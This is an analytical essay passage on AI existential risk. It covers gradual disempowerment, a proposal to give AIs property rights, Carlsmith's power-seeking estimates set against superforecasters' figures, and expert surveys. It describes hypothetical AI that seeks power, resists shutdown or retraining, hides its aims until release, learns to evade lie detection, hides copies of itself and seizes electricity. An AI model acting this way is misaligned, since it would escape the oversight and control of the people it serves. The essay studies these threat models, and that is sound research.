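*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and colleagues, describes a third danger, which would remain even if every AI did exactly as its owner said. Economies and governments serve ordinary people partly because companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can do the work, people lose much of their bargaining power.

Dockworkers can close a port by going on strike, so its managers have to listen to them. Once AI runs the cranes and trucks, a strike no longer closes the port. If the government then gets most of its revenue from automated businesses, it has less need to keep the former dockworkers content. Throughout, each AI obeys its managers and none is hostile, or need even be indifferent, to people. Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose influence in this way through the ordinary incentives of companies and states,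 without any sudden advance in AI, and that this could end in existential catastrophe.

The argument depends on AI replacing human work very widely. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, observes that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to move into new jobs, including supervising AI, as machines take over old ones. People can also have influence without working. Governments pay close attention to pensioners, for example, because pensioners vote. But Kulveit and colleagues' argument makes this less reassuring, because a state that doesn't need its citizens' work or taxes has less to lose by ignoring their votes.

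Narayanan and Kapoor worry about inequality and concentrated power resulting from "the current path of capitalism". They consider these risks extremely serious but unlikely to be existential. Someone could therefore agree with LeCun that engineers can make AI submissive and still expect a bad outcome, because the AI would obey its owners, and most people don't own these systems.

### Could trade keep the peace?

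Most of the arguments so far are about how profit motivates companies. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) suggest letting AIs profit too, by allowing them to make contracts, own property and sue people who damage it, as corporations can. The proposal is meant to protect people from AI with the wrong goals, so it doesn't depend on whether AI is conscious. It applies to AIs of "moderate" power, which would have some chance of defeating humanity but couldn't count on it.

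Under current law an AI is its owner's property. An owner who finds that the AI's goals partly differ from their own will want to shut it down or retrain it, and the AI can expect this. The table gives each side's payoff, with people's first. The numbers are invented, and only their ranking matters. Shutting the AI down for good counts as an attack by people.

| | AI attacks | AI leaves people alone |
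|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000 and 1,000 | 5,000 and 0 |
| **People leave the AI alone** | 0 and 5,000 | 3,000 and 3,000 |

If the AI attacks, people get a payoff of 1,000 by attacking and nothing by leaving it alone. If it doesn't attack, they get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by leaving it alone. Attacking is better for them in both cases, and the same is true for the AI. So both attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if neither had attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A peace treaty wouldn't solve it, because if one side broke the treaty and won, no court would be left to hear the case.

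Courts can enforce small bargains, however. An AI might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time for its own goals. In Salib and Goldstein's model, each trade is worth 3 units to each side, so after 1,667 trades each has earned more than the 5,000 it could have gained by a successful surprise attack. Because trade makes cooperation more rewarding, an AI would need a better chance of victory before rebelling made sense.

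This is harder than the model implies, because the model gives distant gains the same weight as immediate ones. Salib and Goldstein say that dropping this assumption would generally just mean more trades were needed, but that holds only if both sides are patient enough. If the first trade is worth 3 and each later trade counts for 0.1% less than the one before it, even an endless series is worth only 3 ÷ 0.001, or 3,000, which is still less than the gain from a surprise attack.

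Fear is also a problem. Even with trade, a side that expects an attack does better by attacking, because it gets 1,000 instead of 0. If lasting trade is worth 6,000 to each side, a side does better on average by choosing peace only if the other is more than 50% likely to choose it too. If trade is worth 14,000, a 10% chance is enough. The proposal can therefore make peace attractive, but each side still needs some reason to trust the other.

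Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade reduces violence between people. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But neither side in these cases could cheaply replace the other's workers, the way a capable AI might replace human ones.

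Trade also requires people to have something to sell. They could sell land and minerals, but only once, and would then have to sell their work. Salib and Goldstein expect that AI will eventually do every valuable task more efficiently than people. They think it might still hire people because of comparative advantage. Their example is a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. That would cost her $500 in lost fees, so she pays a slower accountant $300 to do it.

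The lawyer is short of time, so she hires the accountant. An AI can copy itself, so it would be short of something else, probably computer chips or electricity. Suppose a robot needs 10 kilowatt-hours of electricity and two hours of chip time to look after a room of servers for a day. A human mechanic needs no chip time, but feeding and housing the mechanic takes 50 kilowatt-hours a day. An AI with plenty of electricity but too few chips would hire the mechanic, while one short of electricity would use the robot and save 40 kilowatt-hours a day.

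Salib and Goldstein accept that their argument fails in the second case, because the AI would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". A chip shortage would be safer for people but might not last, because a capable AI could build more chips, which would need electricity.

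## At which step do the probability estimates part?

For an AI to seize the world's electricity supply, someone would have to build and deploy it, it would have to seek power that nobody meant it to have, and people would have to fail to stop it. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2022) assigns a separate probability to each step in a scenario like this. Other people have since estimated the same steps, so we can see which ones they disagree about.

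### Carlsmith's six premises

The argument concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or military strategy. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from power over people. Unlike advanced AI, they need not be better than skilled humans at nearly everything. All six premises are about the period up to 2070, and each probability assumes the earlier premises are true.

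1. Timelines (65%): it becomes possible and affordable to build such systems.
2. Incentives (80%): there are strong incentives to build them.
3. Alignment difficulty (40%): systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways once in use are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to use.
4. High-impact failures (65%): some systems in use do seek power in this way, and together they cause more than $1 trillion of damage.
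5. Disempowerment (40%): the problem grows until nearly all humans have permanently lost power.
6. Catastrophe (95%): this loss is an existential catastrophe.

Multiplying these gives

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051,

or about 5%. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit all six premises, such as one caused by an AI that somebody built out of scientific curiosity. In May 2022, a year after first publishing the report, he raised the total to more than 10%.

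Carlsmith's estimate for alignment difficulty is as low as 40% partly because developers might make a lot of progress by selecting strongly against any power-seeking they can see in training. An AI might hide its aims until release, but Carlsmith calls this "a fairly specific behavior" that developers will be looking out for. The estimate for disempowerment is also 40%, because a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, falls far short of ending human control. The estimate is still as high as 40% because a world that had let things go so wrong would be in a bad position to recover.

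Carlsmith asks readers to hold these numbers "very lightly". When he tried optimistic and pessimistic figures for the premises, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending partly on his mood.

### What the superforecasters thought

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, asked superforecasters to estimate the probability of the same premises. Superforecasters are generalists with a record of accurate short-range forecasts. Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Carlsmith worked, paid for the project.

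In September 2022, 21 superforecasters, ten with AI expertise, independently gave their estimates and reasons. Good Judgment then moved the questions to a platform where they could challenge each other's views, and other superforecasters added estimates. All of them could make final changes in May 2023. The table gives the superforecasters' median estimates, and the two rounds are easy to mix up.

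| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters, September 2022 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Overall, as stated | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |
| Product of the six figures | 5.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% |

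The final superforecaster figures are higher than Carlsmith's for the first three premises and much lower for the last three. Multiplying the superforecasters' first three figures gives a 42% chance that people can build these systems, have strong reasons to, and find them hard to align. Carlsmith's figures give 21%. But if those three premises hold, the superforecasters' remaining figures imply a 0.5% chance of existential catastrophe, compared with 25% for Carlsmith's.

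The last two rows differ for the superforecasters because the median of several people's totals can differ from the product of their medians for each premise. Suppose Ann gives two premises 90% and 10%, Ben gives them 10% and 90%, and Cal gives them 20% and 20%. Their totals are 9%, 9% and 4%, so the median total is 9%. But the median for each premise is 20%, and 20% of 20% is only 4%. The product of the medians can also be larger than the median total. It was three times as large in September 2022, but only a fifth as large by May 2023.

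Some forecasters also gave an overall probability that didn't match the product of their answers on the six premises. One forecaster's answers multiplied to 0.4%, but their overall estimate was 15%. An overall estimate can reasonably be higher than the product, since catastrophe might happen in a way the six premises don't cover. But this forecaster must have thought such ways much more likely than the one Carlsmith describes, or else distrusted the multiplication.

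### Swapping one figure at a time

To see which premise matters most, we can replace one of Carlsmith's six figures with the superforecasters' May 2023 figure for the same premise and leave his other five unchanged. We can also put one of his figures into their calculation and leave their other five unchanged.

| Premise swapped | Carlsmith's 5.1% becomes | Superforecasters' 0.21% becomes |
|---|---|---|
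| Timelines | 6.3% | 0.17% |
| Incentives | 5.8% | 0.19% |
| Alignment difficulty | 7.4% | 0.14% |
| High-impact failures | 2.0% | 0.54% |
| Disempowerment | 0.64% | 1.7% |
| Catastrophe | 2.2% | 0.50% |

Swapping the two estimates for disempowerment changes the totals most, by a factor of eight in either direction. Swapping either of the other two late premises changes them by a factor of two to three, while swapping any of the first three would push the totals slightly further apart. Timelines also matter little here. If someone now considers the first premise certain and sets it to 100% in both calculations, the totals are still only 7.9% and 0.26%.

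Much of this disagreement is therefore about whether people would catch a power-seeking AI in time and whether they could beat it. The superforecasters' position is roughly that of Omar, the imaginary forecaster who thought bad goals likely and human defences strong. Evidence that alignment is hard would do little to alarm them, because even certainty about the third premise would raise the product of their figures only from 0.21% to 0.36%.

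The line between the third and fourth premises is blurry, however. A forecaster who agrees that alignment is "much harder" in a wide range of cases will include some fairly mild ones, and will then expect a smaller share of them to end in a trillion dollars of damage. It's safer to combine the two premises, which gives 14.5% for the superforecasters and 26% for Carlsmith. That difference is modest, while the eightfold gap over disempowerment remains.

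The last premise is that permanent human disempowerment would be a catastrophe. Whether it would be depends on what the AI would do with its power and on what one thinks a good future contains. In September, nine of the 21 superforecasters gave this premise a probability of 95% or more, and eight gave it 20% or less. The median of such a divided group can change a great deal when a few people join or change their minds, so its fall from 76.5% to 40% may not mean much.

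Leopold Aschenbrenner, who reviewed the report and later worked on alignment at OpenAI, gave this premise a 50% probability. He thought an AI that people had failed to correct would probably have only subtly wrong values, which might even be better than human ones. This disagreement is about the AI's values and comes at the last step of the argument.

Other sceptics disagree with Carlsmith at a much earlier step. Thorstad, whose objections to the power-seeking theorems rest partly on what training can do, put the probability of alignment difficulty at 0.1% and of disempowerment at 0.5%. His overall estimate was 0.00002%. The gaps at the late steps are specific to the superforecasters' median, and not every sceptic fears bad goals but trusts human defences.

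### Does a chain of steps make the risk look smaller?

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, argues that Carlsmith's total is much too low and criticizes the method as well as the figures. He says people who want to appear reasonably unsure will put each step at around 50%. Six such steps multiply to 1 in 64, or about 1.6%, and three multiply to 1 in 8, or 12.5%, whatever the steps are about. Carlsmith's figures fit this pattern fairly well, since six premises at 61% each would also give 5%.

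Soares also tested himself. He gave the three premises of a shorter version 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. His quick figures for all six premises multiplied to 69%. He took the drop as a sign that he had made the mistake too, and said that his real estimate was higher than both results.

It is easiest to mistake dependent steps for independent ones when one hidden cause affects several of them. Suppose a forecaster thinks governments are equally likely to handle AI well or badly. If they handle it well, there is a 10% chance of a major failure and a 10% chance that such a failure would not be contained. If they handle it badly, both chances are 90%. Each step has a 50% probability on its own, and multiplying the two gives 25%. But a major failure would be strong evidence that governments were handling AI badly, so the forecaster should raise the probability of not containing it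 from 50% to 82%, which makes the probability of both steps 41%.

Lifland, who also reviewed the report, gave figures that multiply to 30% and raised a related objection. Listing the steps to a catastrophe encourages readers to imagine one AI and ask whether it would get out of control. Lifland thinks they should instead ask how the world could reach a state in which nobody ever releases such an AI. If 20 developers each have an independent 5% chance of releasing a disastrous system, the chance that at least one does is 64%. Very high probabilities may be correct in such a case, but people hesitate to write them down.

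Carlsmith agreed that it matters whether the world reaches a state like that. But he thought that asking about good outcomes in general would bring in too many other issues, such as people misusing AI that worked as intended. Lifland answered that people could still ask which situations would be stable enough to avoid an obvious catastrophe.

Carlsmith recognized the danger of long chains himself. He warns in his report that people may not fully imagine the earlier premises being true when judging later ones. He also gives a shorter version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which also multiply to about 5%. This is a weak check, because he already knew the longer version's answer and tried to keep his figures consistent with it.

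His better argument is that some predictions require many things to happen. In the exchange with Soares, he gives the example of a person struck by lightning while being eaten by a shark, shortly after winning the lottery. Anyone who judged this as a single event would probably overestimate its probability. In a discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, he makes the same point about AI, saying that people can miss how many things have to go wrong when a claim isn't split into parts. He thinks one must split each argument into the steps it actually has, and state any hidden cause as a separate premise.

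In his original comments, Soares also described a chain of conditions for survival. Perhaps humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and a competent research community. Someone trying to be modest might give these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, and conclude that humanity has only a 22.5% chance of surviving. Carlsmith objected that people might survive even if not all three conditions held, since a mediocre research community could still solve an easy problem. He is right, but a catastrophe could also happen even if not all six of his premises held. In both cases, multiplying the probabilities gives only a minimum for the chance of the outcome, which is a useful estimate only if the routes it leaves out are unlikely.

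Good Judgment's survey asked the superforecasters whether their direct estimates differed from the product of their estimates for each step. Their answers from September 2022 don't settle the dispute. About a dozen of the 21 gave a total that matched the product, so those totals weren't an independent check. A few others went much higher than the product, including the one who gave 15%, while another went down from 16% to 12%.

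The superforecasters also answered two separate questions about artificial general intelligence, or AGI. They gave a 40% chance that AGI would exist by 2070. If it did, they gave a 6% chance that by 2200 humanity would have gone extinct or had its future "drastically curtailed" because people had lost control of AGI. The product of these two estimates is 2.4%, more than ten times the product for the six premises. Soares would predict a higher figure from a shorter chain, but the second question also allowed another 130 years for such a catastrophe to happen.

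Even a large correction for the method would leave the superforecasters' estimates well below Soares's, though perhaps not below Carlsmith's, which would need the same correction. Not all good forecasters give low numbers. Samotsvety, a forecasting group that Lifland helped to found, discussed Carlsmith's report section by section and arrived at 25%. A commenter on *Samotsvety's AI risk forecasts* was puzzled that this was about ten times the estimate on Metaculus, a public forecasting site.

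Neither camp moved far towards the other in the eight-week study, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, and Carlsmith did not move far towards the superforecasters either. He found few of their written arguments persuasive and wasn't sure how much their record on short-range questions should count for events decades away. But he accepted that he had to lower his estimate somewhat, since higher figures from them would have made him more worried.

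### Would people get a chance to step in?

The estimates differ most on whether people could stop a failure from growing. Many sceptics expect several chances to do so. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) collects versions of this view from the press and presents them as a series of checkpoints.

Pinker's checkpoint comes first: people can decline to build a dangerous superintelligence. If they build one anyway, it will still need them to supply electricity, chips and data centres. Blake Richards and three co-authors therefore expect it to preserve humanity, as people have reason to preserve the plants that make their oxygen. It couldn't do without human workers until machines ran the whole economy, and people could call a halt long before then. They could also refuse to give it weapons. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, asked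 in 2016 whether people wouldn't notice an AI trying to wipe them out and turn the computers off. (By 2023 Schmidt was warning of existential risk himself, though mainly from misuse.)

Swoboda and colleagues find the later checkpoints unconvincing because a superintelligence could earn or steal money, hack into weapons systems and hide copies of itself before anyone tried to switch it off. They think the first checkpoint is more promising, but it works only if people can recognise a dangerous system in advance and agree not to build it. They note that no leading AI company joined the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023.

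These criticisms are strongest if the AI is a true superintelligence, but the systems in Carlsmith's premises may be superhuman at only a few things. Carlsmith also expects them to face much better defences than today's, including other AIs working for people. A forecaster picturing these systems can reasonably give disempowerment a much lower probability than one picturing a superintelligence.

Carlsmith expects weaker systems to provide "warning shots", early attempts to gain power that people notice and stop. These could lead to recalls, new laws or international agreements, much as accidents helped reduce the use of nuclear power. But he doubts warnings will be enough. If developers punish an AI for lying, it may learn to avoid only the lies they can detect. More capable systems will also be better at judging which attempts would fail, so warnings could become rarer while the problem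 remained. And climate change shows that governments can understand a danger for decades without solving it.

Soares is more pessimistic. He called the coronavirus a $10 trillion warning shot about pandemics, and predicted that governments still wouldn't ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith found the example fairly compelling, but thought a sufficiently terrible failure would have a different effect. If an AI tried to kill everyone and killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it, he could imagine worldwide bans on research and countries threatening to bomb each other's data centres.

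Soares agreed that such an event might be enough, but he doesn't expect it to happen. An AI would have to be capable enough to do enormous damage but too weak to disempower humanity, and he thinks that range of capability is narrow. AI might pass through it in a weekend, leaving people no disaster to learn from. Carlsmith expects years of work with systems whose faults people can study and correct. He was still sympathetic enough to Soares's point to consider raising his 40% estimate for disempowerment, which would have moved him even further from the 5% that superforecasters later gave.

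## What do surveys and recorded interviews show?

Carlsmith, Soares and the superforecasters worked through the argument for catastrophe step by step before giving their estimates. Most people who build AI have never done that. Surveys roughly measure how worried they are, and a few researchers have tried to find out why.

### The 5% figure

In January 2024, headlines reported that AI researchers saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. The number came from AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the group wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues. In October 2023, 2,778 of them answered, a response rate of about 15%.

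Each respondent got one of three versions of a question about AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". One version covered only the next hundred years, another covered only catastrophes that happen because people can't control AI, and the third had neither limit. The median answer was 5% or 10%, varying by version. The third version had a median of 5% but a mean of 16.2%, because a minority gave much higher figures. Grace and colleagues found that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

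Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the survey after reading its questions. Some of them required respondents to assume that someone will eventually build a machine that outperforms humans at every task, which not every researcher expects. Dietterich declined because he thought almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion. For example, a researcher who sees a 10% chance that anyone ever builds such a machine, and a 20% chance of disaster if they do, estimates the overall danger at 2%. If the question assumes the machine will be built, her answer will be 20%.

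This is a good reason to be careful with those questions. But AI Impacts has published the three versions of the extinction question, and none of them includes the assumption, so it can't explain the 5%.

AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the organisers' reply, deals mostly with a different suspicion, that worried researchers were more likely to answer. The invitation said only that the survey was about "the future of AI progress". About 95% of the people who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction. The most telling check is that the median was also 5% among respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, who are unlikely to have taken part out of strong interest in the subject. These checks can't show what the 85% who didn't respond think, but they make a large bias less likely.

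The wording may matter more. In an experiment by Ezra Karger and colleagues, one group gave probabilities of extinction almost a million times lower when it was shown examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked to answer in the form "1 in X". AI Impacts points out that this is a single experiment, and that a person who meant one in a million would round it to 0% or 1%, not 5%. That objection is fair, though some people may write 5% just to mean that they can't rule something out. AI Impacts itself regards the forecasts as unreliable, and says it isn't clear how many respondents had literal extinction in mind.

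The survey is also three years old. Its later journal version, also called *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues), reports that respondents saw a 50% chance of machines outperforming humans at every task by 2047. A survey a year earlier had put that date at 2060. AI Impacts has since published a 2024 round and summed it up in the title *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. In November 2026, Sandle reported on another survey (*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*), in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. People can want that for very different reasons, as Amodei and Lifland do. A survey that takes a new sample each time can't show whether anyone has changed their mind. That requires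 questioning the same people repeatedly, as the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) does.

Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who regretted taking part in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, complained to Scientific American that it asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen. This is the survey's main drawback for explaining why experts disagree, because Ruth and Omar, the imaginary forecasters who both arrived at 10% from opposite beliefs, would have given the same answer.

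### Tool or agent?

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked about the beliefs behind experts' estimates of existential risk. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and about 10% responded. The 111 participants also included some PhD students and personal contacts. Most of the AI safety researchers came from a fellowship in Cambridge where Field was doing the study.

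To find out what divides people, Field used Claude to extract the main objections to worrying about AI from 42 interviews that another researcher, Vael Gates, had conducted with AI experts. Field then turned the nine most common objections into statements, which participants rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). "AGI" here means AI that is better than the best human scientists at research in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, which is narrower than advanced AI. The table gives average ratings, starting with the statement on which safety researchers and academics differed most.

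| Statement (some shortened) | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always just turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Some AIs, now or later, may have a welfare that matters | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
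| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

Safety researchers and academics nearly agree about whether AI will develop self-preservation drives (3.71 and 3.35), which is close to the question LeCun and Russell argued over in 2019. They disagree much more about whether people can always turn an AI off (1.29 and 2.93). Similarly, Carlsmith and the superforecasters differed less about whether AI would seek power than about whether people could stop it.

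But the safety researchers' averages almost certainly come from only seven people, since all nine averages are whole numbers divided by seven (1.29 is 9 ÷ 7, for example). If their answers varied as much as those of the whole sample, the standard error of their average is about 0.4 for the statement about drives and 0.5 for the one about turning AI off. The gap of 1.64 on turning AI off is too large to be due to chance, but the true gap on drives, measured at 0.36, could easily be zero or as large as 1.

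The wording may also have hidden some disagreement. The full statement included the claim that the drives would emerge "spontaneously". Someone persuaded by Omohundro's chess robot, which protects itself only in order to win, might not call that spontaneous. Similarly, the statement about turning AI off included the word "always", so a person could reject it because of a single exception.

Field concludes that experts fall into two clusters. People who see AI as a "controllable tool" tend to think that it will have no goals of its own, that we can turn it off and that the risks are overstated. They also want AGI sooner. People who see it as an "uncontrollable agent" expect it to have drives for self-preservation and want researchers to worry about catastrophe. Participants who thought we should never build AGI gave the statement that we can turn AI off an average rating of 1.8, while those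 who wanted AGI soon gave it 3.4.

The evidence for the clusters is a set of correlations, some as weak as 0.25. Such correlations can arise when most people hold middling views, as many of Field's participants did. The average response on whether future AIs will be mere tools was 3.06, almost exactly neutral. At least 20% of participants also held a belief from each cluster, since 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated and 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about them. These two beliefs are consistent, because a person can think a danger is exaggerated and still want someone to work on it.

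### Do people worry less because they don't know the arguments?

Field also asked participants how familiar they were with some terms from AI safety, including instrumental convergence. The least concerned participants were the least familiar with them. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research rather than from disagreeing with it.

The paper's abstract wrongly reports that only 21% of participants had heard of instrumental convergence. Participants rated their familiarity on a five-step scale: never heard of it, heard of it, know a little, know a fair amount, and know it well. The 21% are the people on the top two steps. A table later in the paper puts 63% on the bottom two, which leaves 16% who knew a little. At least 37% had therefore heard of the term, and probably more, since the 63% includes people who had heard of it but knew nothing more.

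Knowledge and concern are weakly linked. Knowing about instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with thinking the risks overstated, so it accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion. Another comparison suggests a stronger link but involves few people. Of those who knew the term "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI that is more capable than its supervisors) well or fairly well, 15%, or about four people, agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

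Even a strong link would not show that ignorance causes low concern. People who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety, so the concern may come first. Jobs in AI safety can also create the link, since they attract worried people and teach them the vocabulary. A person can also understand an idea without knowing its name. 51% of participants expected self-preservation drives to emerge, though far fewer knew the term for the argument. LeCun and Thorstad know that argument very well and still aren't persuaded by it. A sceptic could even use Field's reasoning to argue that ignorance of machine learning causes concern, because the most concerned participants knew slightly less about it than others.

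In an experiment within Field's survey, each participant read one of four short texts, chosen at random. Three were warnings, by Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was a news article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. If people were unconcerned only because they hadn't encountered the arguments, the warnings should have made some of them more concerned. Concern rose slightly, but too little to rule out chance. This counts somewhat against the ignorance explanation, although five minutes' reading is little exposure, and only 87 people reached that part of the survey.

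Longer exposure to the arguments seemed to change views more. In March 2026, Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard about his and Yudkowsky's book. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. Before and after the event, 89 people estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment if companies carry on largely unimpeded. The median estimate rose from 50% to 70% (Kestin and Soares, 2026, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*).

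The 20-point rise in the median overstates how much people's answers changed. People chose from seven ranges, and Kestin and Soares used the midpoint of each. The median moved from the 40–60% range to the next one up, which could happen even if only a few people moved up a range. The average rose by about 6 points, and 54 of the 89 people did not change their answer. Those who already knew the subject changed their answers least.

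| Familiarity with the arguments before the event | People | Estimate rose | Estimate fell | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The study had no control group of similar people who answered the same questions twice but heard a different talk, or none, in between. So nobody can say how much of the rise came from the arguments. Some may have come from the manner of Soares, who was also an author of the study, or from a wish to agree with him, though the answers were anonymous. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and its median before the talk was ten times that of AI Impacts' researchers. Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the talk, when people who had just learned a lot might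 have rated their earlier knowledge lower. The drop among the self-described experts comes from only two people.

Before the talk, familiarity with the subject had no significant correlation with how worried people were. Afterwards, the people who had known least were the most worried. In Field's sample, those who knew least were the least worried, and in AI Impacts' sample they had the same median as everyone else. Because the pattern differs across the three samples, unfamiliarity with the arguments is a poor general explanation of why some people don't worry. The Harvard results fit the more modest idea that newcomers are easier to persuade.

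### Eight years of podcast interviews

In an interview, people can give their own reasons instead of only responding to a survey's statements. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract the reasoning about AI's risks from nearly 500 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, released between April 2018 and March 2026. Fridman's interviews last for hours, and his guests have included LeCun, Yudkowsky and many others on both sides.

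The models summarised what each guest said about AI, split each argument into a conclusion and its premises, and labelled each premise as one of five types. They also added premises that a guest seemed to need but hadn't stated, and 76% of the conclusions had at least one such premise. Guests stated nearly all their facts and forecasts, but left out 42.5% of their value judgements and about a third of their causal claims. These unstated premises are hidden assumptions in the sense used earlier, though the models were guessing what the guests had in mind.

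Next, the models compared every optimistic argument about existential risk with every pessimistic one by a different person. They classified the two conclusions as incompatible in 7,526 of the 9,182 pairs. They then looked for the premises on which the two arguments disagreed. Some disagreements depend on others. For example, two people may disagree about whether to evacuate a port only because they disagree about whether a storm is coming. A root divergence is a disagreement that would remain even if the two people settled all their others.

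People make more claims of some types than others, so raw counts of clashes would be misleading. If 30% of the premises in a pair of arguments are causal, we would expect about 30% of the clashes to be causal too. The table compares that expectation with the results for existential risk, using invented examples from the port.

| Type of premise | Example | Expected share of roots | Actual share of roots |
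|---|---|---|---|
| Causal claim | Rewarding the AI for moving containers makes it resist shutdown | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | Within five years, AI will run every port | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current fact | The port's AI has never injured anyone | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Value | Losing control of the ports would be terrible | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definition | A program that resists shutdown counts as an agent | 5.5% | 4.0% |

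Causal claims and forecasts make up about two-thirds of the roots of disagreement. Guests discuss current facts most, but disagree about them only half as often as expected. The same method gave a different result for arguments about AI companions and human relationships, where values made up about 30% of the roots. This suggests that the models can recognise a clash of values when one is present.

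The low share for values doesn't mean that experts have the same values, however. Optimists and pessimists agree that extinction would be terrible, but they might still disagree about how large a chance of it is worth taking for the benefits of AI, as Bengio suspected LeCun and Russell did. That disagreement affects what people want governments to do, but it needn't come up in an argument about whether AI will kill everyone.

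### LeCun against Yampolskiy

One pair is LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who has put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%. LeCun told Fridman that the catastrophic risks are overstated and manageable. He expects AI to improve gradually, reaching the intelligence of a cat first, with engineers adding guardrails at each stage. He said that good AIs can fight any that go rogue, and that every past technological breakthrough has led to countermeasures. He compared AI to the turbojet, which engineers made safe through decades of refinement.

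Yampolskiy compared permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He said such control would require the most complex software ever written to stay free of bugs for a hundred years or more, even while modifying itself. He added that people recover from ordinary security failures but could not recover from an existential one.

Koçak and colleagues report seven disagreements between LeCun and Yampolskiy, three of them root disagreements. The first is about a forecast, whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up. The second is causal, and is about whether good AIs could make a catastrophe recoverable. The third, which the models labelled factual, is about whether we can learn anything from the history of countermeasures about dangers that allow no second chance. The other four, including whether guardrails can guarantee obedience and whether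 better AI is safer AI, supposedly depend on the forecast about gradual progress.

This map is useful, but parts of it are doubtful. Even if Yampolskiy came to agree that progress would be gradual, he could still say that no guardrail stays free of bugs forever, so that disagreement doesn't seem to depend on the forecast. In the other two roots, LeCun disputes the same claim by Yampolskiy, that there is no second chance, so they may be one disagreement about whether people could recover.

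The two conclusions may not conflict. LeCun could accept that permanent safety is impossible to guarantee and still think the danger is small, just as flying is very safe even though nobody can guarantee that an airliner will never crash. Yampolskiy could answer that small risks add up over time when one failure is enough for disaster. A 1% chance of losing control each year becomes about 63% over a century, while a 0.01% chance becomes about 1%. They would then be disagreeing about the size of the yearly risk, which isn't mentioned in either of the extracted arguments.

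### Design or emergence?

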